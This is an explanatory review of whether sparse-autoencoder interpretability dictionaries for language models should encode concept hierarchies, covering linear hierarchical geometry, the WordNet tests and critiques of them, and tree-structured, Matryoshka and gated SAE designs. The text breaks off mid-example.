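# Should Interpretability Dictionaries Use Geometries Designed for Hierarchical Data?

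## What an interpretability dictionary is and what makes it flat

An interpretability dictionary is a set of vectors that researchers learn from a neural network's internal activity. They can approximately rebuild any state of the network by adding up a few of these vectors. Researchers hope that each vector stands for one concept a person can name, such as French text, a security flaw in code or the Golden Gate Bridge. Most of this work concerns large language models and is part of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside trained networks. Concepts form hierarchies (every dog is a mammal, and every mammal is an animal), but the usual dictionary is a plain list. Researchers disagree about whether this mismatch calls for a different kind of dictionary, and perhaps for a different kind of space.

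### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each token at each layer. This list, called an activation, is a vector, which can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension for each number. In a transformer, the standard design for language models, the central activations form the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define it as the sum of a token's initial embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer reads from the stream through a linear map, computes a result, and adds it back through another linear map. The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

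The residual stream's individual coordinates have no special meaning. If you rotated the whole space, and rotated every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to match, the model would behave as before. Anyone looking for concepts in the stream therefore has to look for directions. Individual neurons inside the layers are not much better as units of analysis. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

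The assumption that concepts are directions goes by the name of the linear representation hypothesis. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, write it as a sum:

x ≈ ρ₁w₁ + ρ₂w₂ + … + ρ_d w_d

Here x is the activation, each w is a fixed direction, and each ρ measures how strongly the input has some property, such as mentioning a dog. If there are more properties than dimensions, the directions can't all be perpendicular, so measuring the activation along one direction also picks up a little of the others. Representing more properties than there are dimensions is called superposition. Networks can still work this way because only a few properties are present at a time.

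The evidence for the linear representation hypothesis is good but partial. Amplifying a "Golden Gate Bridge" direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet pushes the model's text towards the bridge. But transformers represent the days of the week on a circle, which no single direction captures. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore distinguish a strong version, in which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The circles are evidence against the strong version, and the weak version is so loose that it is hard to refute. Results also depend on which feature a researcher tests. In a model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers identified discs as black or white with only 62–75% accuracy, but reached 99% when they classified them as "mine" or "yours". *The Linear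 Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) goes further and treats the hypothesis as a family of claims. The important omission for hierarchies is that nothing in the sum of directions relates "dog" to "animal", although each gets its own direction.

### The sparse autoencoder

Researchers do not know the directions in advance, so they estimate them, most often with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that they train on a large collection of activations from one place in the model. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, give the standard form:

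f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁

The first line is the encoder. It multiplies the activation x by a matrix, adds a bias, and applies σ, typically ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of the resulting code f are the latents. Each latent indicates whether its atom, a column of the decoder matrix W_dec, is active and how strongly. Together, the atoms make up the dictionary. The second line adds up the active atoms, weighted by their latents, to produce the reconstruction x̂. The loss penalizes squared error and the total size of the latents, and λ sets the relative weight of the two. Variants change the sparsity rule. A JumpReLU SAE penalizes the number of active latents, while a TopK SAE keeps only the k largest latents and drops the sparsity penalty.

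Suppose a toy dictionary has three atoms in two dimensions: animal = (1, 0), dog = (0, 1) and vehicle = (−0.6, −0.8). Let the encoder's rows equal the atoms, with each encoder bias at −0.1 and the decoder bias at zero. Multiplying the activation x = (2, 1.1) by the encoder's rows gives 2, 1.1 and −2.08. The bias lowers these to 1.9, 1.0 and −2.18, and ReLU sets the negative value to zero, so the code is f = (1.9, 1.0, 0). The decoder returns 1.9 × (1, 0) + 1.0 × (0, 1) = (1.9, 1.0). The squared error is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With λ = 0.01, the sparsity term adds 0.01 × 2.9 = 0.029, for a loss of 0.049. A researcher would read the code as "animal, and in particular dog, and no vehicle".

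Real dictionaries differ from this one mainly in scale. He and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 atoms on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, aiming for 80 or 160 active latents per token. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 atoms on a layer with 512 neurons. A dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million atoms, of which roughly 12 million are ever active. Shi and colleagues warn against treating such figures as the number of concepts in a model, because the researcher chooses how many atoms a dictionary has.

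### Parents, children and trees

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) defines a hierarchy between two features by implication. One feature is a parent of another if the second, the child, never occurs without the first. For example, "animal" is a parent of "dog". *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (Grandien, Steinmann et al., 2026) also allows looser cases, such as "tennis" and "tennis racket", where the child is an aspect of the parent and usually, but not always, implies it.

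A hierarchy is a concept tree when every concept below the root has exactly one parent. When a concept may have several parents, the hierarchy is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a network of one-way links in which no path leads back to its start. The standard example is WordNet, a database of English words that links each noun sense to more general senses. Its main entry for "dog" has two parents, "canine" and "domestic animal". Both lead to "animal", the first through carnivore, placental, mammal, vertebrate and chordate, and the second directly. WordNet is therefore a DAG, although people often call it a tree.

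When researchers fit SAEs to hierarchical concepts, they see feature splitting, in which several narrower latents in a larger dictionary replace one broad latent in a smaller one. A latent for mathematics, for instance, may split into one for algebra and another for geometry.

Feature absorption occurs when a parent feature's latent doesn't fire on some inputs that contain the feature, because a child feature's latent already represents it there. In a dictionary for Google's Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that fired on most tokens starting with S but not on "short". The latent for "short" already included the S direction, so only one latent had to fire instead of two, which lowers the sparsity penalty.

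Splitting can look like the discovery of a hierarchy even when the data has none. Shi and colleagues report an experiment by Makelov and co-workers, who drew data from a mixture of two Gaussian clouds in 100 dimensions. Over a wide range of penalty weights, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents achieved a lower loss than the best dictionary of two, so splitting can lower the loss even when the data has no finer structure. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) concludes more generally that dictionary learning "cannot help splitting hierarchies", and that what researchers see in a dictionary comes partly from the tool's assumptions.

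### Two senses of "flat"

A dictionary is flat in one sense, more clearly called unstructured, when it contains no information about how its atoms are related. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that the order of the atoms is arbitrary, because permuting them and the encoder's rows and biases in the same way leaves every reconstruction unchanged. In the toy dictionary, nothing marks "dog" as belonging under "animal" rather than under "vehicle", and a person has to supply that link after reading the labels.

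The other sense is geometric. Euclidean space is flat because it has zero curvature. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, and the shortest path between two points is a straight line. Hyperbolic space has constant negative curvature. The angles of its triangles add up to less than 180 degrees, and area or volume grows exponentially with radius (*Hyperbolic Geometry and LLMs*, 2025). An SAE decoder is Euclidean because it scales vectors and adds them, and the loss measures error as squared Euclidean distance. Yang, B and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperbolic Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, call it an open question whether Euclidean space is the best choice for language models.

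A dictionary can have either property without the other. Several SAEs, for example, have a tree but remain Euclidean. The SAE in *From Atoms to Trees* (2026) learns a series of levels of increasing size and assigns every feature a parent in the next coarser level. In one branch, a feature for science, technology and research is the parent of one for scientific disciplines, whose children are a feature for words containing "science" and another for names such as biology or physics. *Digging Deeper* (2026) instead uses a gate, following the design in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025). A child's latent can contribute only when its parent's latent is active, and the decoder then sums the two contributions as ordinary vectors. Both designs fail the shuffling test, because swapping two parents without their children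 changes the model.

The reverse combination, curvature without hierarchy, is easy to construct. A dictionary can place its atoms on a sphere or in hyperbolic space and record no links among them. Hyperbolic space has room for a tree, but a set of points in it does not determine which point is the parent of which. Outside dictionaries, *Mapping Semantic & Syntactic Relationships with Geometric Rotation* (2025) already uses curvature without a tree, representing changes of meaning between sentences as geodesic arcs, the shortest paths on a curved surface.

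Some dictionaries have part of a hierarchy. A Matryoshka SAE, one of the variants in *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), requires the first block of atoms to reconstruct the input on its own, which encourages the early atoms to be coarse and the later ones fine. This orders the atoms from general to specific but doesn't link them to parents.

### Three things that have a geometry

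"The geometry of concepts" can refer to three different objects, and an argument about one of them does not automatically carry over to another.

Training fixes the shape of the cloud of activations, and the choice of dictionary doesn't change it. For example, the activations for the days of the week form a circle. An SAE with straight atoms can still approximate that circle, but only by using several atoms, each covering part of it.

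Another is the arrangement of the atoms, meaning the angles and distances between them and the kind of space in which those distances are defined. The arrangement depends on the SAE's training and design, so two dictionaries for the same activations can have quite different arrangements.

The remaining object is the region of activation space in which a given latent fires. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) calls this region a receptive field, a term from neuroscience. With ReLU or JumpReLU, each region is a half-space, everything on one side of a flat boundary. With TopK, a latent must also have one of the k largest pre-activations, and its region becomes a union of pyramid-shaped pieces. The paper argues that an SAE can isolate only concepts whose layout suits its regions, so the choice of encoder limits what a researcher can find. *A Geometric View for Understanding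 Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) adds that people interpret regions in practice. Researchers name a latent after the examples that activate it most strongly, and a direction does not define a set of examples without a bias and an activation rule.

In the toy dictionary, the "animal" and "dog" atoms are at right angles. The "animal" latent fires wherever the first coordinate exceeds 0.1, and the "dog" latent wherever the second does, so neither region contains the other. At the point (0, 1), "dog" fires without "animal", which violates the definition of parent and child. In this dictionary, "dog" firing implies "animal" firing only if the network never produces activations like that one, and the atoms do not determine which activations the network produces.

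There are four views on what, if anything, should change. The first is that linear dictionaries already represent hierarchy, because parents and children take up predictable positions among the directions of Euclidean space. The second is that dictionaries should stay in Euclidean space but have the tree built into their structure, as levels, links or gates. The third is that hierarchy calls for hyperbolic space, whose volume grows with radius the way the number of nodes in a tree grows with depth. The fourth is that concepts are regions that contain one another, which can be represented with order embeddings, which turn "is a kind of" into a coordinate-by-coordinate inequality, or box embeddings, which put a child's box inside its parent's. Lee and colleagues trace the hyperbolic and region-based methods to earlier work on word meaning by researchers who thought standard Euclidean representations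 were poorly suited to hierarchical relations. The views differ on how much Euclidean space distorts the distances in a tree, how tree-like the activations of real models are, whether absorption comes from the geometry or from the sparsity penalty, whether a curved or region-based dictionary can be faithful to the network (that is, consist of parts the network itself uses), and how to test whether a dictionary has recovered the right concept tree.

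## The view that linear dictionaries already represent hierarchy

A linear dictionary could represent a hierarchy without a special geometry if language models arranged general and specific concepts in a regular way. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) gives the most precise argument that they do. It argues that the vector for "bird" is the vector for "animal" plus a perpendicular vector that narrows "animal" to "bird".

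### The causal inner product

Park and colleagues study the last step of a language model, in which it turns its final activation λ(x) into a prediction. The model stores an unembedding vector γ(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. It takes the dot product of the final activation with each of these vectors, and the softmax function converts the resulting scores (logits) into probabilities:

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x) · γ(y))

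Whether two vectors are at right angles depends on how angles are measured, and the model doesn't determine how to measure them. You could multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix and every final activation by the inverse transpose of that matrix. The dot products between activations and unembedding vectors would stay the same, and so would the predictions, but the angles between unembedding vectors could change.

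Park and colleagues therefore choose the inner product by what the concepts mean. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary freely, as the sex of a person and the language of a text can. A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of causally separable concepts perpendicular. Park and colleagues estimate it by whitening the unembedding vectors:

g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) (γ(y) − E[γ])

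Whitening subtracts the vocabulary's average vector and rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction. The ordinary dot product between whitened vectors then serves as the causal inner product.

### A parent plus a perpendicular refinement

Park and colleagues define a vector as representing "is an animal" if adding it to the final activation makes animal words more likely without affecting choices that are unrelated to being an animal or that arise only among animals. For instance, it must not make "cat" more likely relative to "dog". Adding a vector v changes the log-odds of "cat" against "dog" by v · (g(cat) − g(dog)), so every animal word must have the same dot product with v. With a suitable choice of origin, every other word has a dot product of zero with v. The animal words' shared dot product also gives v a definite length, which it needs for adding and subtracting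 concepts to make sense.

The relation between parent and child follows from the same requirement. The difference bird − animal controls which kind of animal the text is about. Steering towards "animal" must leave that choice alone, so the two vectors have to be perpendicular:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

Suppose animal = (2, 0, 0), bird = (2, 1, 0) and mammal = (2, 0, 1). The refinements (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are both perpendicular to "animal", and so is the difference between the siblings, (0, 1, −1). But "bird" and "mammal" are far from perpendicular to each other. Their cosine is 0.8, because they share the animal component. The pattern continues down the tree, where the step from "animal" to "mammal" is perpendicular to the step from "mammal" to "dog". (If every step had its own perpendicular direction and the same length, squared distances would reproduce path lengths in the tree.)

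Sibling concepts should also form a simplex, which is a triangle for three concepts and a tetrahedron for four. If the vectors for mammal, bird and fish lay on one line, moving along that line couldn't make fish more likely without changing the relative odds of mammal and bird. So if a model can assign any combination of probabilities to a set of mutually exclusive concepts, their vectors need at least as many dimensions as a simplex.

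### The WordNet tests

To estimate a concept's vector, Park and colleagues collect all the vocabulary words that fall under its WordNet entry. They then look for a direction along which those words have a large average and a small spread, using a variant of linear discriminant analysis:

direction ∝ Cov(g_w)† E(g_w)

Here g_w is the whitened vector of a random word under concept w, and † marks a pseudo-inverse, used when a matrix has no inverse. The vector's length is the average projection of the words onto this direction. The main test covers 593 noun concepts and 364 verb concepts in Gemma-2B, each with at least 50 words in the vocabulary. The noun results in LLaMA-3-8B are largely the same. When a WordNet concept has several parents, Park and colleagues use only one.

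The vectors generalize to words that weren't used to estimate them. Park and colleagues estimated each concept's vector from 70% of its words and projected the other 30% onto it, on a scale where theory predicts 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. Held-out members had projections near 1, and random words had projections near 0. When they shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the projections of held-out members also fell to about 0.

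In a steering test, the average effects were as predicted. Adding the plant-to-animal direction raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 and changed the log-odds between mammal and reptile words by only −0.06. But the mammal–reptile change had a standard deviation of 1.2, and a shift of that size multiplies or divides the odds for a particular pair of words by more than three. The test also isn't fully independent of the data used to find the directions. For any prompt, the change in log-odds is the dot product of the added vector with the difference between two words' unembedding vectors, and Park and colleagues estimated the added vectors for this test from all the words, including those they scored.

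The central prediction is that the cosine between a parent vector and the step from parent to child should be zero. It is close to zero across the WordNet hierarchy, but this depends on the whitening. With the ordinary inner product on the centered vectors, the cosines move away from zero and the pattern fails.

### Nonsense categories

Two random vectors in a high-dimensional space are almost always close to perpendicular. The cosine between them has a standard deviation of 1/√n in n dimensions, or about 0.02 in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions. Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that this, together with the whitening, makes Park and colleagues' results trivial.

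They reran the method on categories that should not have any special geometry. An earlier forum post, *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, lists "toaster", "penguin", "jelly", "cactus" and "submarine" among the words in one nonsense category. The plots for such categories show the same right angles and simplices as the plots for animals, and so do plots made from random, untrained unembedding vectors.

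*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* uses a small example to show how whitening could produce this. If a model has six tokens, a to f, and six dimensions, whitening can make all six token vectors perpendicular to one another. The example invents a category "blegg" that contains a, b and c, and a category "lant" that contains only a. If the blegg vector is the average (a + b + c)/3 and each token vector has length 1, its dot product with "lant" is 1/3 and its dot product with itself is also 1/3. The step from "blegg" to "lant" is therefore perpendicular to "blegg", even though the categories are meaningless. (The post uses the sum a + b + c instead of the average, but with the sum the step is not perpendicular.) Gemma has about 256,000 tokens in 2,048 dimensions, so whitening can't make them all perpendicular, but the post argues that they will still be nearly so.

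The objection is decisive against the evidence from simplices. Any four points form a tetrahedron unless they lie in one plane, so a picture of four categories forming one provides almost no evidence.

The test on emotions is less damaging to Park and colleagues' theory. Their vector for sadness measures whether a word belongs to the sadness category, so the theory predicts a value of zero for joy words. Both posts find values near zero, but argue that they should be negative because joy and sadness are opposites. In the theory, the contrast between the two emotions would lie along the difference of their vectors.

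### Shuffled baselines

Park and colleagues test the right angles between parents and refinements against more than one baseline. In one, they replace each concept's parent with a random concept, and the cosine goes from near zero to strongly negative. They take this as evidence that the right angles are not a by-product of high dimensions, but high dimensions predict a negative cosine here. If a concept's vector c and a random parent's vector p are perpendicular and equally long, the cosine between c − p and p is −1/√2, or about −0.71. The baseline does show that a child shares a component with its true parent that it doesn't share with a random concept. It doesn't show why, and one mundane explanation is that every word under "bird" is also under "animal", so the two estimates use some of the same data.

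Shuffling the unembedding vectors among the words isolates the effect of this overlap. When Park and colleagues used all the words, the shuffled vectors also gave cosines near zero, so a value near zero is not evidence by itself. They then estimated each concept from its own random 70% of words, so that the child's sample was no longer a subset of the parent's. The cosines stayed near zero for the real vectors but fell to around −0.2 for the shuffled ones.

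That drop is about what chance would produce. If the word vectors are random and perpendicular, the category vectors are simple averages instead of discriminant estimates, and the child has half of its parent's words, the expected cosine is about −0.24. The real vectors don't show the drop because the words in a genuine category share a common component, so two different samples of them give nearly the same estimate. A nonsense category of toasters and penguins has no such component and should behave like the shuffled words. The plots in the posts can't show this difference because, like the original plots, they display the same words used for the estimates.

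The similarity between siblings answers the objection more clearly. If everything in the space were nearly perpendicular, the vectors for "bird" and "mammal" would be too. In Gemma they have a substantial cosine, as the shared animal component requires, and across WordNet the cosines between concepts follow distance in the hierarchy. Shuffling removes the similarity between siblings. The high-dimensional argument therefore undermines the evidence from simplices and from right angles taken alone, but not the evidence that children contain a component of their parent.

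### From child to parent inside the network

Park and colleagues' method applies only to the final layer and to concepts named by single-token words. SAEs usually work on earlier layers, and many concepts have names that span several tokens. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (Sakata, Ito and colleagues, 2026) addresses both limits with a method called Linear Hierarchical Encoding.

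Sakata and colleagues estimate a linear map from a child's activation in one layer to its parent's activation in a later one (layers 12 and 21 in Llama 3.1 8B). For a child such as "Tokyo", they take the activation at its last token and calculate how small changes to it would alter the later activation for "Japan", which gives a matrix of derivatives. They average these matrices over eight examples to obtain the map, then apply its approximate inverse to the parents' activations. This gives one direction per parent, such as "part of Japan", in the space of its children's activations.

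They tested the directions on four models and on hierarchies of places, people, organizations, organisms and research topics. They fitted the maps on some branches (such as Europe, the Americas and Oceania) and tested them on others (such as Asia and Africa), using only facts that the model already got right. Accuracy is the share of children for which the correct parent's direction has the largest dot product with the child's activation. Causality is the share of edits that succeed. An edit that moves Paris to Germany subtracts "part of France" and adds "part of Germany" at every layer. It succeeds if the model then scores Germany above France.

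| Method (Llama 3.1 8B) | Accuracy | Causality |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the children's activations | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Linear classifier (support vector machine) | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| Linear Hierarchical Encoding | 0.75 | 0.56 |

The controls are strong. Shuffling the parent labels at test time reduced accuracy to below 0.02 in all four models, and random directions of the same length almost never changed the answer. A small nonlinear network reached only 0.34 accuracy on Llama 3.1 8B, so nonlinearity did not help in that comparison.

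Reading a parent from an activation does not guarantee control over that parent. For organisms in Qwen3 14B, accuracy was 0.76 but causality was only 0.12. The useful directions also differ between domains. A map fitted on one domain often identified parents in another, but its edits worked much less well there, and for some pairs of domains they almost never worked. These results favor many local hierarchies over a single set of coordinates for the "is a kind of" relation.

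Sakata and colleagues then tested whether editing the direct parent also changes higher ancestors. In one successful case, they changed Tiberias's country from Israel to Morocco, and without further edits the model rated Northern Africa above Western Asia as the city's region and Africa above Asia as its continent. When the new country was in the same region as the old one, the region and continent should not have changed, and in Llama 3.1 8B each stayed the same in 85% of cases.

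The changes are less orderly when all three levels should change. For places in the same model, the new country overtook the old one in 30% of cases, the new region in 56% and the new continent in 63%. In roughly a third of cases, the model moved a place to a new continent but still ranked its old country above the new one. This would not happen if the edit changed the country first and the continent only as a result. More likely, the direction for a country also contains information about its continent, and this coarser information is easier to change. That fits the idea of a child as a parent plus a refinement, but it is not an edit to a coherent tree, and Sakata and colleagues do not claim that it is. Across all five domains, only 1,400 of the 4,035 predictions that should have changed in Llama 3.1 8B did so. In most of the failures, the model's top answer stayed the same.

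### Co-occurrence and the coarse-to-fine pattern

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, explain why a hierarchical arrangement would appear at all. They start from the observation that words close together in WordNet also tend to appear close together in text. For each pair of words they compute

M_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / ½(P_ij + P_i P_j)

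where P_ij is the probability of finding the two words near each other and P_i and P_j are their separate frequencies. M is zero if the words meet only as often as chance predicts. In English Wikipedia, its average falls roughly exponentially with the number of steps d between two words in the hierarchy, following f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). Each extra step removes about 70% of what is left.

This matters because word2vec, an older method that gives each word a single vector, in effect builds its vectors from the leading eigenvectors of M. An eigenvector of M is a pattern of values over the words that M only rescales, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. The leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues, are the main directions in which the word vectors vary, also known as principal components.

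In a hierarchy where "organism" splits into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish", the pattern with +1 on "flower", −1 on "tree" and 0 elsewhere is an eigenvector of M. Every other word is equally far from "flower" and "tree", so it stays at 0 when the pattern is multiplied by M, and the pattern is scaled by f(0) − f(2), which is about 1.8. The split between "bird" and "fish" has the same eigenvalue for the same reason. A pattern with positive values on the plant branch and negative values on the animal branch has a larger eigenvalue, about 2.7, because nearby words on the same branch share a sign and their contributions add up. The largest eigenvalue, about 3.5, belongs to a pattern in which every word has the same sign. In order of decreasing eigenvalue, the components therefore separate the hierarchy from coarse to fine. Nava and Wyart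 prove that this order holds in any perfectly regular binary tree whenever co-occurrence is positive and falls with distance.

WordNet is much less regular, so they sampled 15-word binary trees from it, after removing words without one clearly preferred sense and allowing each remaining concept only one parent. They then compared the leading components of the real word vectors with the predicted components. The match was well above shuffled baselines in word2vec and in the unembedding vectors of Gemma 2B. It was much weaker, but still above the baselines, in the middle layers of Gemma and of a small Llama model.

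They also ran Park and colleagues' estimator on artificial word vectors built from the fitted curve alone, without a language model. The step from parent to child was again nearly perpendicular to the parent, including when each concept used its own random 70% of words. The artificial vectors showed more scatter than Gemma's, and the angles were not exactly 90 degrees even without noise. Using random parents moved the cosine well away from zero, as it did in Park and colleagues' version.

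### Whether the model uses the geometry

Park and colleagues derive the right angles from a requirement that a model be able to adjust general and specific concepts independently. Finding these angles in Gemma is not evidence that the model meets this requirement or has a mechanism for handling hierarchies, because Nava and Wyart show that artificial vectors not used for any task have nearly the same arrangement.

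An arrangement that comes from word statistics can still affect what a model does, and in the final layer it must, because the model calculates every prediction from dot products with the unembedding vectors. It is not known whether earlier layers rely on the separation between a parent and its refinements. Sakata and colleagues' edits are the best evidence that parent directions matter inside the network, and the edits work mainly in the early layers. Restricting them to layers 1–10 of Llama 3.1 8B left causality at 0.40, while restricting them to layers 12–21 reduced it to 0.04. But these experiments didn't test whether the directions are perpendicular in the way Park and colleagues describe. There is no accepted counterpart to the causal inner product for internal layers, so it isn't clear which angles a test should measure.

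There is therefore good evidence that models encode parents linearly, but much weaker evidence that they use the particular geometry found in the final layer. Park and colleagues report no link to hyperbolic geometry, but they did not look for one in their experiments.

Even if a network encodes hierarchy linearly, an SAE may not find it. Park and colleagues point out that atoms for "animal", "mammal" and "bird" would point in similar directions and could be hard to tell apart. They suggest looking instead for "animal" and for refinements such as bird − animal. An ordinary dictionary can include those atoms, but the sparsity penalty favors one active latent over two. As with absorption, this favors a single latent for the complete "bird" vector over separate latents for the parent and the refinement. Muchane and colleagues based their gated SAE on the geometry that Park and colleagues describe.

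## The view that the tree belongs in the dictionary's structure

When an SAE misses a hierarchy that the network encodes linearly, several research groups attribute the failure to the dictionary being an unstructured list of atoms, not to Euclidean space. They still use ordinary vectors as atoms and a decoder that adds them up, but they build parent-child relations into the training loss, the encoder or an explicit set of links.

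### Why the encoder limits what a dictionary can find

Hindupur and colleagues give the general argument for redesigning the SAE. They look at the encoder's last step, which turns the vector v = W_enc x + b_enc into a sparse code f. In ReLU and TopK SAEs this step is a projection, meaning that f is the point of some fixed set S that lies closest to v:

f = argmin ‖π − v‖² over all π in S

For ReLU, S contains every vector without negative entries. For TopK, the vectors in S must also have at most k nonzero entries. If v = (1.9, 1.0, −2.18), ReLU gives (1.9, 1.0, 0), while TopK with k = 1 gives (1.9, 0, 0). Training still searches for the dictionary with the lowest loss, but it can use only codes that the projection can produce.

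The set S also determines the region where each latent fires, and therefore which concepts the latent can isolate. Hindupur and colleagues call this a duality between encoders and data. A ReLU or JumpReLU encoder suits concepts that a flat boundary separates from everything else. A TopK encoder suits concepts that differ in angle and all need the same number of dimensions. Conversely, a researcher who knows how concepts are laid out can design an encoder to fit them.

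Hindupur and colleagues' experiments on artificial data support this. They generated five clusters of points in 128 dimensions, with intrinsic dimensions from 6 to 126, and a TopK SAE reconstructed a cluster well only when k exceeded that cluster's dimension. In a two-dimensional test, no straight line could separate one of the clusters from the others, and no ReLU or JumpReLU latent had an F1 score above 0.5 on that cluster. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 when both are perfect. They then built an SAE for such data, called SpaDE, whose latents respond to the distance between an activation and a learned point, and its best latent scored 1 on that cluster.

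All of these concepts were mutually exclusive, so the experiments don't cover nested concepts such as "dog" and "animal". The duality still suggests that a hierarchy needs an encoder that puts the region for "dog" inside the region for "animal". Two independent ReLU latents don't guarantee this. In the toy dictionary, "dog" fires without "animal" at (0, 1). A gate that turns off a child latent whenever its parent is off does guarantee it, because the child's region becomes the overlap of its own half-space and its parent's. But the gate increases the error when the data doesn't follow the hierarchy. At (0, 1), it would turn off the only active latent and raise the squared error from 0.01 to 1.

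### Tree-structured sparse coding

The idea of making atoms depend on their ancestors is older than language-model interpretability. Jenatton, Mairal and colleagues (2010), in *Proximal Methods for Hierarchical Sparse Coding*, arrange the atoms of a dictionary in a tree and allow a code α to use an atom only if it also uses all of that atom's ancestors:

α_j ≠ 0 ⇒ α_k ≠ 0 for every ancestor k of j

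They replace the usual sparsity penalty with one that encourages this pattern:

Ω(α) = Σ_g w_g ‖α_g‖

Each atom has one group g, which contains the atom and all its descendants. The vector α_g is the part of the code that belongs to the group, w_g is a weight, and the norm is either the Euclidean length or the largest absolute entry.

In a chain from "animal" to "dog" to "setter", with all weights equal to 1, the code (0, 0, 1) means that only "setter" is active. The ordinary penalty is 1 for this code and 3 for (1, 1, 1), so it favors leaving out the ancestors. With the largest-entry norm, the tree penalty is 3 for both codes, because "setter" belongs to all three groups and already sets the maximum in each. Once a child is active, activating its ancestors up to the same strength adds nothing to the tree penalty.

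Jenatton and colleagues first tested the penalty on wavelets, a fixed dictionary of image patterns naturally ordered from coarse to fine. On 12 standard images with moderate noise, the Euclidean version of the tree penalty gave an average signal-to-noise ratio of 26.4 decibels, against 25.3 for the ordinary penalty. The tree was known in advance in that test, and even when they learn the atoms as well, they must specify the tree's shape before training. Non-negative codes, which most SAEs use, also require care, because forcing entries to be non-negative can create extra zeros that break the ancestor rule.

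### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the hierarchy in the loss and leave the rest of the SAE almost unchanged. They choose a series of increasing sizes m₁ < m₂ < … < m_n and require the first m_i atoms to reconstruct the activation without the others:

loss = Σ_i ‖x − x̂_i‖²

Here x̂_i is the reconstruction from the first m_i latents. A small extra term revives latents that have stopped firing. They used five nested dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents.

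An atom in the smallest dictionary contributes to all five reconstructions, while an atom among the last 34,816 contributes to only one. Suppose "animal" is in the smallest dictionary and "dog" is only in the largest. If "animal" didn't activate on dogs because "dog" already represented them, the four smaller dictionaries would reconstruct dogs badly, and the loss would rise. So "dog" lowers the loss most by adding what "animal" leaves out.

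In a toy test, Bussmann and colleagues generated 20-dimensional data from a known tree of features in which children appear only with their parents. The Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap, while a standard SAE's parent latents did not activate when their children were present. On a small model trained on children's stories, a standard SAE with 1,000 latents had a latent for female words that did not activate on "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also learned latents for the two names, but its general latent still activated on both.

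On Gemma-2-2B, with an average of 40 active latents per token, the Matryoshka SAE explained slightly less of the variance in the activations than a standard SAE with the same sparsity rule (70% against 72%), and training took about 50% longer. It needed one latent on average to identify a word's first letter, compared with three for the standard SAE. It also had much less absorption.

A Matryoshka SAE records no parent links, so a researcher has to infer them afterwards, usually from which atoms fire together. The early atoms reduce the error most across the whole dataset, so a narrow but very frequent pattern could come before a broad but rare concept. Martin-Linares and Ling (2025), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, add that atoms within a block can still be redundant or mix several concepts, and that separate training runs may not produce the same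 atoms.

### Latents that open sub-dictionaries

Muchane and colleagues move the hierarchy into the gating. Their hierarchical SAE, or H-SAE, has a top-level dictionary, and each of its atoms has a small dictionary of its own. The small dictionary operates only when the top-level atom is active:

x̂ = Σ_j [ z_j d_j + U_j SAE_j(V_j x) ]

The sum runs over the k most active top-level latents. The first term is the usual one, a latent z_j times its atom d_j. In the second, V_j maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions, SAE_j keeps the strongest of its 16 or 64 sublatents, and U_j maps the result back. The two terms correspond to Park and colleagues' parent and refinement.

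The input "a red setter" illustrates the difference from an unstructured SAE. Suppose the activation at "setter" is (3, 2, 1), where the first coordinate represents being a dog, the second what separates setters from other dogs, and the third redness.

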